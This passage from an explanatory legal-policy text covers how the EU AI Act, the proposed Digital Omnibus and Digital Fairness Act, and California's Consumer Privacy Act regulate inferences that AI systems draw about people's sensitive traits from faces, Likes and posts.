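The EU's AI Act restricts a narrower set of inferences. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. A company in the EU could not sell a program like Wang and Kosinski's for this purpose, though the Act exempts systems built solely for research.

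Written posts, Likes and photos of rooms fall outside the ban because none of them measures a person's body. A program may not infer that a man is gay from his face, but the ban does not stop it from using his Likes for musicals or a flag on the wall behind him. Likes predicted men's sexual orientation at least as well as a single photo of the face did, so accuracy does not explain the distinction. A better reason for it is that people can stop clicking Like but can't avoid showing their faces in public, although hiding Likes has proved a weak defence. The ban's list of attributes does not include health, age or personality.

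Another ban in the Act does cover inferences from text. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits scoring people over time by their social behaviour or by "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who rejected tenants because of personality scores computed from years of Facebook posts might break this rule. The condition about unrelated settings is close to the idea of contextual integrity.

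The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but changed little for inference. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) describes them as covering AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images and video. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also postpone the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The high-risk category includes software that employers use to select applicants. The amendments also make it easier to process data to detect bias. This helps with work like that of Rai and colleagues, who had to know which users were Black to show that their depression models failed for them.

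### EU proposals in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. A leaked draft would have narrowed the definition of health data to data that directly reveal someone's state of health, undoing the 2022 ruling for illnesses inferred from posts. The published version left that change out, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules* notes.

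The European Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person. A company could then hold a detailed inferred profile under a code number and fall outside data protection law, even though in one test AI agents identified most users from their posts alone. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. Member states rejected it in October 2026 when they agreed their negotiating position, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

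Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI models on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. For sensitive data, a Council of the EU paper describes an exception that the Commission proposed for developing and operating AI. It would apply only if the organisation does not aim to process such data and some remains anyway. A company that set out to infer users' religion could not rely on the exception, but the developer of a general-purpose model that could do so might.

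None of this is law yet. Duball reported on 23 November 2026, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, that negotiations between the EU institutions had not begun. The Commission hoped the European Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, and a parliamentary adviser expected Parliament to miss the February target.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU law already bans online platforms from targeting adverts by profiling that uses sensitive data. Article 12 of the proposal would extend this ban to other traders, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it. An advertiser could therefore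 still target people whom a model rates as anxious, provided the rating does not count as health data.

### How California treats inferences

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. The definition covers personality, which is not on the EU's list of sensitive data.

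In 2022 California's attorney general issued a formal opinion that consumers who ask a business what it holds about them are entitled to see the inferences it has generated internally, even if it drew them from public records. By the same reasoning, the California Consumer Privacy Act may exclude a public post but still cover the profile that a company infers from it. The business need not reveal how it made the inference.

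The Act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue, so it does not cover a private individual who uses a chatbot to infer someone's attributes. The right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which may exclude inferences the business made. Consumers can ask for corrections, but the business may request documents first, so someone wrongly labelled as ill could have to provide documents showing that they are healthy.
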